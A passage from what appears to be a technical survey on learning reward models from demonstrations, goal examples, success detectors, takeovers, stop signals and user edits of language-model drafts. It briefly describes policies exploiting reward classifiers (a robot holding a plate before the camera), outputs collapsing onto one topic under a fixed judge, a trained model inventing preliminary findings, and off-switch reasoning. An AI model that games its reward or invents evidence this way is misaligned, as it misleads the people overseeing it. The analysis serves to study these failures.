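Zeng and colleagues turn each demonstration into a comparison by treating the written answer as better than the current model's answer. They fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, train the language model against it, and repeat. No one checks whether the written answer is better, so the labels will get worse as the model improves. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but accuracy on the safety questions fell from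 62.2% to 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. One possible reason is that ordinary helpful conversations contain few refusals, so the demonstrations do little to teach the reward model when to prefer one.

Three other projects apply the idea behind Ho and Ermon's classifier to language models that reason before they answer:

- Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to score the reasoning itself. To stop it from merely recognising the expert's style, they count the model's own reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and add expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples.
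- Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show the critic an expert answer and a model answer side by side and ask which is the expert's. The critic may also declare a tie. Without that option, it would have to guess once the two were equally good, and its rewards would be noise.
- Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a separate judge that sees one final answer at a time. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set.

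The table compares these rewards with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. All figures are accuracies except those for poems and grant abstracts.

| Source | Task | Fine-tuning | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | School mathematics, with solutions by people | 70.1% | 85.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Harder mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Poems that GPT-5 preferred to a human poet's | 5.9% | 25.0% |
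| Bou and colleagues | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% |
| Bou and colleagues | Working out a molecule's chemical formula | 94.5% | 81.6% |
| Bou and colleagues | Grant abstracts that language models took for the real one | 4% | 35% |

The advantage is largest where the demonstrations omit the working. A model fine-tuned on multiplication answers alone has to output the digits at once, whereas a model trained on a reward can find its own way to work them out. Training with an exact checker gave 93.8% on multiplication, and the learned reward did about as well. On the harder mathematics, the checker gave 66.2% and the learned reward did worse. Fine-tuning did better on the chemistry task, perhaps because explicit reasoning matters less there. The learned reward also worked much better when it scored each solution once at the end. Fanconi and colleagues reached 85.8% that way,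 but only 38.4% by scoring every token.

Of these tasks, writing grant abstracts is the closest to ordinary professional writing. Bou and colleagues gave the model only the title of a proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, and asked people with or pursuing biomedical doctorates to pick out the generated abstract from a pair. They picked the wrong one 55% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. Before training, they were wrong 44% of the time, but the margin of error is about nine points, so the improvement is uncertain. The trained model also invented preliminary findings to motivate its hypotheses, since it had no real ones, and a reward for resembling good answers discourages such inventions only if the judge can detect them.

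The judge also has to keep learning. In a related test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write biomedical abstracts against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Training the judge alongside the model prevented this loss of variety. But such a judge learns to distinguish the references from that model's recent outputs, so anyone reusing it as a general reward model should first test it on answers from other sources.

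### Showing only the finished result

Showing what success looks like is often easier than achieving it. Someone who can't steer a robot arm can still photograph a properly set table. A developer then trains a classifier with these photographs as positive examples and pictures of other states as negative ones, and uses the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward.

Such a reward depends only on what is visible at the end. If crossing the rug leaves no mark, photographs of the robot on the far side fit all three reward functions in the rug example equally well.

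A policy can also exploit the classifier's false positives, which are failures labeled as successes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one state in a thousand. Its test accuracy would look excellent, but a policy that explores 5,000 varied states has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false positive. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to return to it. For example, a robot that should set a table might instead learn to hold a plate in front of the camera.

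Fu and colleagues addressed this in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). They treat success as an event that may happen at any step, and ask which actions a policy would take if the event were certain to occur. To learn the probability of the event, they train a classifier throughout reinforcement learning, with the person's examples as positives and the policy's latest states as negatives:

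D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the learned log-probability of success, which serves as the reward. If the policy exploits the classifier, the states it reaches become negative examples and their scores fall. Once the policy starts to succeed, real successes also become negative examples, but they are positive examples too, so they keep higher scores than the exploits.

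Learning a reward from examples of the goal requires examples varied enough to cover the successes that the policy will reach. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh and colleagues therefore had a real robot show a person selected states, and the person labeled each as a success or failure. The person had to label only a tiny fraction of the states the robot visited.

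Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov removed the separate reward function in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021). Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier to predict whether an action will lead to success later on. If C is its output, the odds C / (1 − C) satisfy

odds now = (1 − γ) · P(success now) + γ · average odds at the next step

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives less weight to later success. With γ = 0.9, a state in which success is certain and permanent has odds of 1, the step before it has odds of 0.9, and the step before that 0.81. The policy simply chooses actions with high odds. The method did better in its authors' experiments than earlier ones that learned a reward function first. Hatch and colleagues later adapted the approach to recorded data, in *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (2023). For someone who needs a reward model, though,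 both methods have a drawback. The odds depend on how the policy behaves and how the robot moves, so they don't carry over to a different robot as a reward function might.

### Current success detectors

Many robotics teams now skip the goal examples and instead give the written instruction and a video of the attempt to a vision-language model, which judges whether the attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

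Early in training, a detector with an accuracy of 0.77 can reward more failures than successes. Suppose a robot succeeds on 10% of its attempts and the detector misclassifies 23% of both successes and failures. About 73% of the attempts the detector rewards will be failures.

False positives matter most for a reward, but few benchmarks report them separately. One FailBench source consists of 30 staged kitchen accidents, all of them failures. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 60% of them as successes and Gemma-4-31B labelled 27%, though the two models had nearly the same average score. The researchers read some of Gemma's reasoning, though not systematically, and found that the model tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini's average score from 0.773 to 0.797.

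Specialised training has helped mostly on familiar data. All five purpose-built detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they were trained from. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for its detector on new episodes from a robot model that also appeared in training. On robots and laboratories that were not in its training data, the detector ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from.

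Published accuracy can also mislead when a test set contains mostly failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the detectors in FailBench, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set where 80% of attempts had failed. On a balanced sample, it labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures.

A robot's own report of success cannot replace a detector. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated episodes of each of two tasks, all flagged as successes, and found that 47.6% had failed on a task of passing an object between grippers and 31.8% on an insertion task. The simulation varied the friction and position of the objects, so these rates may not apply to a real workplace. A builder should measure the detector's false-positive rate on failures from the policy being trained, and again as the policy changes.

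### Preferences in the state of a room

People also leave evidence of what they want in places where they have lived or worked. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) describes a robot that must cross a room with a vase in the middle. Nobody has told it to avoid the vase. But people have been walking through the room, and if they didn't care about the vase, one of them would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can infer from the intact vase that it should go around.

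This is the method mentioned earlier that adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the present state. A clean rug is evidence about people's preferences, just as an intact vase is. Suppose the rug started clean, crossing it always leaves a mark, and people choose between crossing, going around and staying put with β = 1. On a single trip, they avoid the rug with probability 0.29 if crossing is harmless, 0.76 if it is mildly bad and 0.98 if it is very bad. The robot's posteriors after seeing a clean rug depend on how many trips people have made.

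| Trips before the robot arrived | Harmless, mildly bad, very bad |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| One | 0.14, 0.37, 0.48 |
| Five | 0.00, 0.21, 0.79 |
| None or five, equally likely | 0.24, 0.30, 0.46 |

After five trips, the clean rug is stronger evidence than the stop signal in the earlier example, and nobody had to give feedback. If nobody has been in the room, the clean rug is not evidence. The robot needs to know roughly how long people have been acting in the room and what it was like when they started. It also needs a model of how actions change the room. The calculation above is wrong if someone vacuumed the rug this morning or if shoes don't mark it.

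Interpreting some states requires less knowledge of the past. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Shoes rarely end up in a line by chance, so someone must have made the effort to arrange them. An intact vase shows only that nobody broke it, which is informative only if people had the opportunity to break it. One of Shah and colleagues' test rooms has a vase where nobody would normally walk. It would be intact whether or not people cared about it, so their method does not learn to protect it.

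The robot must also assume that people want it to avoid whatever they avoid themselves. For example, people may stay off a rug because their boots are muddy, but not mind a robot with clean wheels driving over it.

Summing over every possible history is feasible only in small, simple worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) replaced the sum with neural networks that simulate backwards from the present state to what people probably did. In a physics simulator, this method could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled while an expert policy was performing it.

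## Corrections, takeovers and stop signals

Demonstrations give little information about states the person never visited. People watching the system can provide some of this information by reacting to the states it reaches by itself. They can push a robot onto a better path, take over the controls for a while, or press stop. If they don't intervene, that is also evidence, provided they were watching.

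### Pushing a robot onto a better path

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on a robot arm as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual scheme, the arm yields like a spring while someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, so a person who wants a mug carried lower has to hold the arm down for the whole trip.

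The robot scores each path with a weighted sum of features, such as the path's length and its height above the table, and plans the path with the highest score.

1. It estimates the path that the person wanted. A push acts at one moment, so the robot spreads its effect smoothly along the whole plan: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H. Here ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the bent one, and U_H is the push, which is zero at every other moment. The number μ sets the size of the bend and the matrix A sets its shape. Bajcsy and colleagues base A on acceleration, which keeps the bent path smooth.
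2. It shifts the weights towards the features of the bent path: θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)). Here θ is the list of weights, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α is the step size.
3. It plans again with the new weights and follows the new path for the rest of the task.

The returns in the rug example fit this scheme. Reaching the far side is worth 3, the full detour subtracts 1, and contact with the rug has a weight of 0, −2 or −5, depending on the reward function. Suppose the robot starts with a rug weight of 0 and sets off across the rug. The person pushes it sideways onto a path with 20% of the original rug contact and 60% of the full detour. With α = 2, the rug's weight becomes 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. Crossing is now worth 1.4 and going around is worth 2, so the robot goes around.

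The update rule approximates the Boltzmann model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the probability of a bent path rises exponentially with its reward minus a penalty for the effort of bending the plan that far. They approximate the sum over all possible paths near the robot's current plan, and keep only the most probable weights. The robot can then learn while it moves, but it has no estimate of how uncertain its weights are.

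In their study, ten people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. They tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing, and got paths closer to the desired one. They rated how well the robot understood them at an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for impedance control. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. The researchers had shown everyone the desired path in advance, and only one weight was wrong in each task, so the study shows that pushes can convey a known goal when the robot already has the right features.

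A push usually changes several features at once. The push off the rug also made the path longer, so a robot that updates both weights would raise the detour's weight from −1 to −1 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.2. It would then prefer long routes for their own sake. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, here the rug. With a simulated person who pushed inaccurately, this reduced the number of time steps that needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

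They also tested the restriction with twelve people, and it led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. When two weights were wrong at the start, the robot also ended with a better reward function. When only the weight for the cup's height was wrong, the robot learned the weight for the cup's angle more accurately but the weight for its height less accurately. The restriction saved neither time nor force in either task. It seems a sensible default where people can't easily change one feature without disturbing another.

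### Taking over the controls

A takeover provides evidence through its timing, through the person's actions, and through the periods in which they let the system run.

HG-DAgger, a standard method, uses only the person's actions. It adds each takeover to the training data as a short demonstration and retrains the policy to copy it. The new data cover the states that follow the policy's own mistakes, where behaviour cloning goes wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the bound on regret then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. But the method relies on the person acting well. *RLIF* gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

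RLIF instead learns from when the person takes over. It assigns a reward of −1 to the last step before each takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The person only has to notice that something is going wrong, which is often easier than correcting it well.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill. In the main condition, a supervisor took over with about 95% probability whenever its own action was better than the robot's by a set margin, according to a separate value function. The table shows scores on a task in which a simulated hand rotates a pen. A reference expert scores 100.

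| Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

With the weakest supervisor, RLIF scored far above that supervisor. This result depends on the supervisor judging well despite acting badly, and RLIF did worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate. They also tried the method on a real robot arm with a human operator. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, it inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

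RLIF's reward is less useful as a reward model because it measures only whether someone intervened. A good trip, a mediocre trip that the person tolerated and a bad trip that nobody saw all score 0. Bıyık objects in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that a uniform penalty also discards information about how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve.

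Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. They assume that the person has an action a in mind, drawn from the Boltzmann model, and takes over if it is sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover | a) = F(Q(s, a) − Q̄ − c)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, Q̄ is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. The formula uses expected actions because a person usually has to intervene before seeing what the robot will do.

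The next table applies this model to a robot at the edge of the rug. The three reward functions start with equal probability, β is 1, and c is 1 unless the row gives another value.

| What happens | What the person expected | Harmless, mildly bad, very bad |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes over | Crossing | 0.08, 0.26, 0.66 |
| The person takes over and goes around | Crossing | 0.00, 0.28, 0.72 |
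| No takeover | Crossing | 0.57, 0.41, 0.02 |
| No takeover, with c = 3 | Crossing | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 |
| No takeover | Going around | 0.26, 0.38, 0.37 |

The timing alone is stronger evidence that crossing is very bad than a demonstration of "around", which gave a probability of 0.48. Silence is also strong evidence if the person expected the robot to cross and could easily have intervened. If they expected it to go around, their silence is almost no evidence about the rug.

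Korkmaz and Bıyık train one network as the policy and another to represent what the person expects. They train the two together to predict when takeovers occur, and also train the policy to copy the person's actions. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference between two action values equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the actions, so the method needs no reward function. Someone who wants a reward model can use the same likelihood but would have to compute the action values from the candidate reward.

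In MILE's test on a real robot arm, the initial policy was trained on 120 demonstrations and could not fit an octagonal block through its hole. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods based on imitation barely improved. The test did not include RLIF, and RLIF's 100% success rate on peg insertion came from a different robot and task, so the two figures can't be compared.

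In simulation, MILE matched or beat all the methods it was compared with, but the simulated people followed MILE's own model of when to intervene. A study with ten real participants is better evidence for that model. The model predicted their takeovers more accurately than either an ordinary neural network classifier or always predicting no takeover.

### Three ways to model a stop

A stop shows when a person intervened, but not what the robot should have done instead. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced the idea that a stop carries information about reward. In the game, a robot that is unsure how good an action is can take it, switch itself off, or let a person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a rational person who knows the action's value allows it only if that value is positive. In the rug example, when a box blocked the way around, crossing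 was worth 0.67 on average. Letting the person decide yields 3, 1 or 0, for an average of 1.33, because they would stop the robot if crossing were very bad. The robot therefore benefits from leaving the switch alone, and if the person uses it, the robot learns that the action's value was negative.

Learning from stops in longer tasks requires a likelihood, which gives the probability that a person stops the system under a given reward function. The simplest one uses the Boltzmann model to treat each stop as a choice between halting and continuing, as in the earlier rug calculation. It suits a single, clear decision by someone who knows what the system will do next, as when a robot displays its plan and waits.

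*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses a choice of stopping time:

P(t | R) = e^(β·R(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σₖ e^(β·R(ξ₀:ₖ))

Here ξ₀:ₜ is the trajectory up to time t, and the sum covers every time the trajectory could have ended. The model assumes that the person sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best place to end it, so it fits cases where someone reviews a plan or a recording.

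For live supervision, a hazard model is usually more realistic. Baur and colleagues include one in their joint learner. It gives the probability of a stop at step τ if none has occurred before:

h(τ) = 1 − e^(−λ·Σ ρ^(τ−t)·Δₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t up to τ. Δₜ is the value lost at step t by not taking the best action, λ describes how unforgiving the supervisor is, and ρ determines how quickly the weight of old mistakes decays. The likelihood of a stop at τ is h(τ) multiplied by the probability that no stop came earlier.

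The models can give very different posteriors for a late stop. Suppose the robot crosses the rug in its first step and reaches the far side in its second. The table shows the posteriors for a stop as the robot starts to cross and for a stop just after it leaves the rug, with β = 1, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 1. The harmless, mildly bad and very bad cases are listed in that order.

| Model | Stop as it starts to cross | Stop after it has left the rug |
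|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Stopping time | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 |
| Hazard | 0.00, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.00, 0.37, 0.63 |

By the second step, halting can't undo the crossing, and finishing the trip is worth 3 more points under every reward function. The binary model therefore learns nothing about the rug. Under the stopping-time model, someone who found crossing very bad would have ended the trajectory at the edge of the rug, so a late stop suggests that the rug is harmless. That conclusion is wrong if the person was just slow to react. The hazard model still counts the earlier mistake.

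Delays affect takeovers as well. RLIF penalizes the step just before the person intervenes, which may be harmless. Reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to the steps that led there, so a short delay need not ruin the result. MILE predicts each takeover from the current state alone, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this misses people who wait for a recoverable failure before taking control. A builder can measure the delay by staging a few obvious errors and recording how long people take to respond.

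The hazard model gives a stop zero probability if the robot has made no mistake. If the rug is harmless and the person stops the robot to answer the door, the model permanently rules out the true reward function. Adding a small background probability of stopping for unrelated reasons prevents this. With a background probability of 5% per step, the late stop gives posteriors of 0.10, 0.37 and 0.53.

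The RLIF experiments show how much unrelated interventions can lower performance. When every takeover came at a random time, the average score fell from 77.8 to 35.1 on the pen task, but only from 108.5 to 90.9 on a simulated hopping robot. The damage should be smaller in practice because some interventions will be meaningful, but a builder can't assume that the effects of the unrelated ones will cancel out. Asking people to give a reason with a single tap after each stop would let the builder discard many of the unrelated stops.

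Even a well-timed stop doesn't show what the system should have done. In Baur and colleagues' simulations, stops gave strong evidence about unsafe regions but little about where to go instead. If the interface also lets people correct the robot, their choice to stop it rather than correct it is informative too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* suggests modelling the choice between kinds of feedback as another reward-based choice, since someone who could have steered the robot but halted it probably thought halting was the better response.

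### Interrupting a coding agent

Software agents also produce logs of interventions. Anthropic analysed millions of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in 9%. Experienced users also let it act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. The figures are from early 2026, before the current models.

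CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that people tend to stop reviewing each action as they gain experience, and intervene only when needed. The increase in interruptions therefore doesn't show that the agent did worse work for experienced users. A new user can refuse a bad command at the approval prompt, whereas someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so the same objection appears in different parts of the log. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the trend may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. A reward model that counts interruptions but ignores refused approvals would be biased by how people set up the tool.

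An interruption shows that someone was present and preferred stopping the agent to letting it continue. It does not show which of the agent's actions prompted it, if any did. The user might have remembered another requirement, found the answer themselves or needed to leave. The user's next message often makes the reason clear. If the user tells the agent to leave a certain file alone, the objection is clear, but a request for an extra feature may have nothing to do with the work so far. The builder should therefore store the interruption with the preceding actions, the approval settings, the user's next message and any changes the user then makes to the code.

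Uninterrupted turns are harder to interpret. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* gives the median length of a turn as 45 seconds, so the agent may often finish before the user has read what it did. Even an explicit approval may not mean that the user considered the action carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention.

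### Allowing for inattention

A simple model of inattention includes the probability q that the person was watching. If a watching person would stop the system with probability p, the probability of a stop is q·p and the probability of silence is 1 − q·p. When q is the same under every candidate reward function, it cancels out of the posterior after a stop. Inattention therefore makes stops rarer but no less informative, and it weakens the evidence from silence.

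When we calculated earlier that the probability of "very bad" after silence was 0.07, we assumed that the person was watching the robot cross the rug. If there is only a 50% chance that they were watching, the probability is 0.23.

Repeated silence can mislead a learner even when q is right on average. Suppose the robot crosses ten times and nobody stops it. If the person has an independent 50% chance of watching each crossing, the probability of "very bad" falls to 0.003. But if there is a 50% chance that they were in the room for all ten crossings and a 50% chance that they were away for all ten, it falls only to 0.27. The second calculation is often better, because someone who has left the room misses every crossing.

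The log should therefore record attention for each period of supervision as well as an overall average. A robot could use a camera to check whether anyone is facing it. A coding tool could record whether its window was visible and whether the user opened a change before approving it. These checks can't establish that the person understood what they saw, but they can identify periods when silence is not evidence of approval.

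## Edits and rewrites of model outputs

People who ask a language model to draft an email often edit the draft before sending it. The edit, like a push that corrects a robot arm's motion, changes the system's output into something the person likes better. Developers can collect these edits with little extra effort, because people make them anyway to get a usable email.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to tell a colleague about a change to a meeting.

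- Draft: "I hope you are well. The meeting has moved to Thursday."
- Sent version: "The meeting has moved to Friday."

The simplest way to use this edit is to treat the sent version as a demonstration and fine-tune the model on it. This method doesn't use the draft, and the model learns to write "Friday" even if the request didn't mention a day.

The pair can also serve as a comparison in which the sent version is preferred. The two emails differ only in the greeting and the day, so one or both of those changes must explain the choice, whereas two independently written emails would differ in many ways.

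A builder can instead treat the size of the edit as a penalty. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the person deleted five words and replaced one, so the distance is 6, or 0.55 per word of the draft. A network can learn to predict this penalty from the request and the draft, and the negative of its prediction is the reward. Unedited drafts can also be used for training because they have a penalty of zero, even though they provide no pair to compare. But this penalty gives the greeting five times as much weight as the day, although only the wrong day would make someone miss the meeting.

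Finally, a language model can read both versions and describe the user's preference in words, such as "leaves out pleasantries". The assistant follows this description in later emails, and a judge model can score new drafts against it. The user can also read the description and correct a wrong guess, such as "prefers meetings on Fridays".

### Learning from small improvements

People rarely turn a draft into the best possible version. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, prove that a system can still learn well if they only make it somewhat better. In each round of coactive learning, the system presents its best guess y, and the user returns an improved version ȳ. The proof assumes that

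U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α·(U(y\*) − U(y)) − ξ

Here U is the user's reward function, y\* is the best possible output, and α is the fraction of the possible improvement that the user makes. The slack ξ covers any shortfall in that round. If the draft is worth 2, the sent version 4 and the best email 10, the user has made a quarter of the possible improvement.

Their algorithm assumes that U is a weighted sum of features. After each round it adds the features of ȳ to the weights and subtracts those of y, which is the update for a push on a robot arm with a step size of 1. After T rounds, the average regret is at most

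Σξ / (αT) + 2B·‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

where B is the greatest length of a feature vector and w\* is the vector of true weights. The proof compares two rates of growth. The system always shows the output that its current weights score highest, so an update never points in the direction of those weights, and their length after T rounds is at most 2B√T. Meanwhile, each update raises the product of the learned and true weights by exactly the reward that the user gained. That product can't exceed 2B√T·‖w\*‖, so the total gain from edits is limited, and the regret is limited with it.

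The system doesn't need the value of α. If users make a quarter of the possible improvement, the second term is four times as large as with perfect edits, so it takes sixteen times as many rounds to shrink to the same size. The first term may never shrink. Suppose users never fix a flaw worth 1 point. Once it is the only flaw left, they return every draft unchanged, ξ equals α in each round, and the bound allows a regret of 1 point forever.

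Shivaswamy and Joachims studied the web searches of 16 students to check whether ordinary behaviour provides real improvements. For each query, they made a new list with the student's clicked results at the top. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human assessors' relevance judgments.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* by training on pairs of drafts and improved versions. Their version learned faster than ordinary RLHF on three benchmark tasks, even with weak or noisy feedback. One advantage is that editors can supply responses the model would not have proposed.

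### Putting the preference into words

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) started the recent work on edits to language-model drafts. In its framework, PRELUDE, an assistant infers a description of the user's preference from past edits and tries to minimise the total edit distance over many rounds. Its method, CIPHER, does this without changing the model's weights.

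1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the descriptions stored with them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, which the assistant follows in its draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the language model writes a new description to explain it. Otherwise CIPHER stores the one it has just used, because a model that has to explain an empty edit would conclude that the user has no preferences.

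Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Retrieving similar requests helped because the preferences depended on the kind of document. A method that kept a single description of preferences for all documents did worse on summaries than the assistant that learned nothing.

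The user in these experiments was GPT-4, following hidden preferences such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. The system may learn less from real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) analysed data from 30 people who each adapted ten summaries for children or busy managers. Putting a person's last five edits in the prompt did not significantly improve the results. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did, but the eight people in that group mostly just cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitated to credit the method. When GPT-4o played the user, its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people.

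One inferred description correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but it gave no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter. A developer can catch such failures by redrafting the same text with the new description and checking whether the result is closer to what the user wrote.

### Imitation, comparison or cost

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues analyse the three ways of training directly on edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026). They assume that people are more likely to edit towards better text than away from it, and have at least a small chance of turning any draft into the best response. Under these assumptions, their guarantee for imitation includes an error that more data doesn't remove, which is larger when the original model was far from ideal and users rarely fix everything. The guarantee for comparisons doesn't include this error,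 but it requires data that cover the kinds of response the new policy will write. Learning the cost is most efficient when a simple function predicts it and the logged drafts include enough of what a good policy would write.

They then trained a small Llama model on edits by a simulated user. A thorough user fixed everything that violated their preferences, while a partial user fixed a random selection of the violations. The table shows the edit distance per word of the draft when a thorough user edited the trained models' drafts, so lower is better.

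| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation did much worse on summaries when the edits were partial, as the theory predicts. Training on comparisons was more robust to partial edits, but on summaries it produced a worse model than no training when the edits were thorough. Models trained on comparisons, with or without imitation, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetition, but it may still have affected the scores.

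Combining the two losses worked best on summaries but sometimes didn't help on emails, so it is worth testing against comparisons alone. Another option is to deploy several trained models and gradually favour the one whose drafts people edit least. In these tests, this was never the best choice, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost objective because it was hard to implement.

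Imitation can also fail when the aim is a model that edits drafts. *HelpSteer3* (2025) reports that a model trained on human edits often returned the draft unchanged, although the training data contained no such cases. A likely reason is that people keep most of the original words when they edit, so a model can predict most of the edited text by copying the draft. Counting the outputs that are identical to their drafts reveals the problem.

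### What professional writers change

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs from three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits and gave a reason for each. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%).

Writers who had not seen the paragraphs before then ranked the original, the human edit and a language model's edit. They put the human edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. This supports treating an expert's edit as the winner of a comparison.

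The size of the edit is a much weaker signal. Its correlation with the writer's score for the original was −0.31, and Gröner and Chiou found −0.32 between edit distance and ordinary users' ratings. Edit size therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in judged quality. People also differ in how much they edit. When three writers worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about 6. Anyone who uses edits as a negative reward should therefore standardise them for each person.

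In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same team trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and the writers' scores for each paragraph. On a benchmark of writing quality, a model trained on comparisons reached 67.7%, one trained on scores reached 73.4%, and one trained on both reached 74.3%. A strong general-purpose reward model reached 60.5%.

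A tool for detecting AI-written text reached 65.0% on the same benchmark without learning anything about quality, so the new reward model's success may come partly from recognising human writing. But the model agreed with professional writers 66% of the time when every option came from a language model, so it has learned more than that. Its median score also rose by 0.2 with each expert edit to a draft, though its training data included only unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

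### Code suggestions

A coding tool can observe whether a developer accepts a suggestion, rejects it, or accepts it and changes it later. The company Cursor trains its products on such signals. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trained Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next change. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should suggest a change only when p is above 25%.

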